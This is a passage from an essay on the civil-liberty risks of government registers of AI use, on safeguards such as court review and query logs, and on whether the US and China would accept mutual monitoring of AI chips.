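In 1956 Alabama made a similar demand for the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a state court fined it $100,000 for refusing. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1958 that Alabama could not compel the lists, because previously identified members had lost jobs and faced threats. An AI register that recorded purposes could reveal more than a membership list, since it might show which newspaper was using a model to search leaked documents.

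Favouring allies is harder to detect. A regulator who had caught several software firms switching models could fine the one whose owner had criticised the health minister and quietly drop the other cases. The facts would still justify the fine. Better visibility makes this easier, because an official who knows of more violations has more to choose from. Choosing cases at random, or publishing reasons for dropping them, would make favouritism easier to spot.

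A register gives a hostile government a ready-made list. Defenders of registers can answer that the government could compile its own from subpoenas and commercial data, but that would take time, and someone might object along the way.

The objection to being observed matters even if no abuse occurs. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) evaluates AI oversight partly by *non-domination*, the principle from political philosophy that nobody should hold an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. In practice, the people affected must be able to challenge, review and override decisions. Even if a minister never misuses a register, it fails this test if the people in it can't find out how officials use it or contest that use.

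### Purpose limits, courts and query logs

A law that limits what officials may use records for protects people only as long as the legislature keeps it in force. US law restricts census answers to statistical purposes, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

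Someone has to check authorities' requests for data. Under the EU's 2010 agreement on SWIFT data, the US Treasury may search the records only to investigate terrorism, and the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each request before SWIFT supplies anything. Data protection inspectors examined the first requests and found that Europol had approved all of them, although they were too vague for a proper check.

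Courts are more independent, provided they see individual requests. Los Angeles once required hotels to record their guests' details and show police the register on demand. A know-your-customer law could require something similar of cloud companies. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2015 because a hotel owner who refused risked arrest before any neutral party had reviewed the demand. But the ruling protected hotel owners and gave their guests no say. A cloud company could likewise hand over a hospital's records without contesting the demand, and the hospital might never find out.

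Each year the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for collecting foreigners' communications from American companies, but it doesn't approve each target. An FBI analyst searched the data collected this way for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers later concluded that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to justify the search. The search broke rules the court had approved, and the reviewers caught the breach because the system had recorded the search.

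That is the argument for logging official queries and letting outsiders see the log. Estonia lets residents check online which agencies have consulted their records in several state databases. The United States publishes only yearly totals for the FBI's searches, but even these had some effect. The number of searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year, after the FBI changed its software so that staff no longer searched this data by default. But a total doesn't show how many searches were improper, and a detailed public log could warn a suspect, so its publication would often have to be delayed.

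Requiring a court to approve each request for AI records is the best way to prevent improper searches, and a query log is the best way to detect any that still occur. For example, a health regulator could receive monthly totals freely but need a judge's permission to read a doctor's prompts, and the hospital could see all of the regulator's queries after six months. These safeguards would not restrain a government that ignored its courts, and the only reliable protection against that is to collect less data.

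### Whether states would let each other look

States are also observed, and they have more power to refuse than a hospital does. Monitoring of AI chips has so far been one-sided. The United States wants to know where exported chips are and who rents them, and offers China no information about American data centres in return. Monitoring would be easier to accept if it were mutual, but the talks of autumn 2026 did not produce such an arrangement.

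*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

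The two governments have signed no publicly known agreement that lets either inspect the other's AI. The incident channel comes closest to mutual observation, but each side would report only what it chose to. Unwritten agreements are also easy to dispute. When Washington issued its chip rule in November, China's commerce ministry said it departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge whether the rule departed from that consensus because no text of it has been published.

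The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is a proposal, and no other state has publicly committed itself to a text. Disclosure and independent checks could let countries observe one another, but if each country appointed its own checkers, the others would receive little more than a declaration. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain may therefore ask other countries for checks before it has written them into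 such a law itself.

Rivals have accepted mutual observation before. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, until inspections stopped during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Warheads were covered during inspections, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could similarly count the AI chips in a building without learning much about the models running on them. Logs and weights would be much harder to share, because they contain the secrets each side most wants to keep.

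Even a count of chips would cause a problem that counting missiles did not, because some of the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres are there in breach of US export law. An honest Chinese declaration would therefore also give American prosecutors evidence. China would probably declare such chips only if Washington promised not to use the information to enforce export controls. Congress would find that promise hard to accept, since its main reason for wanting to track chips is to catch smugglers.
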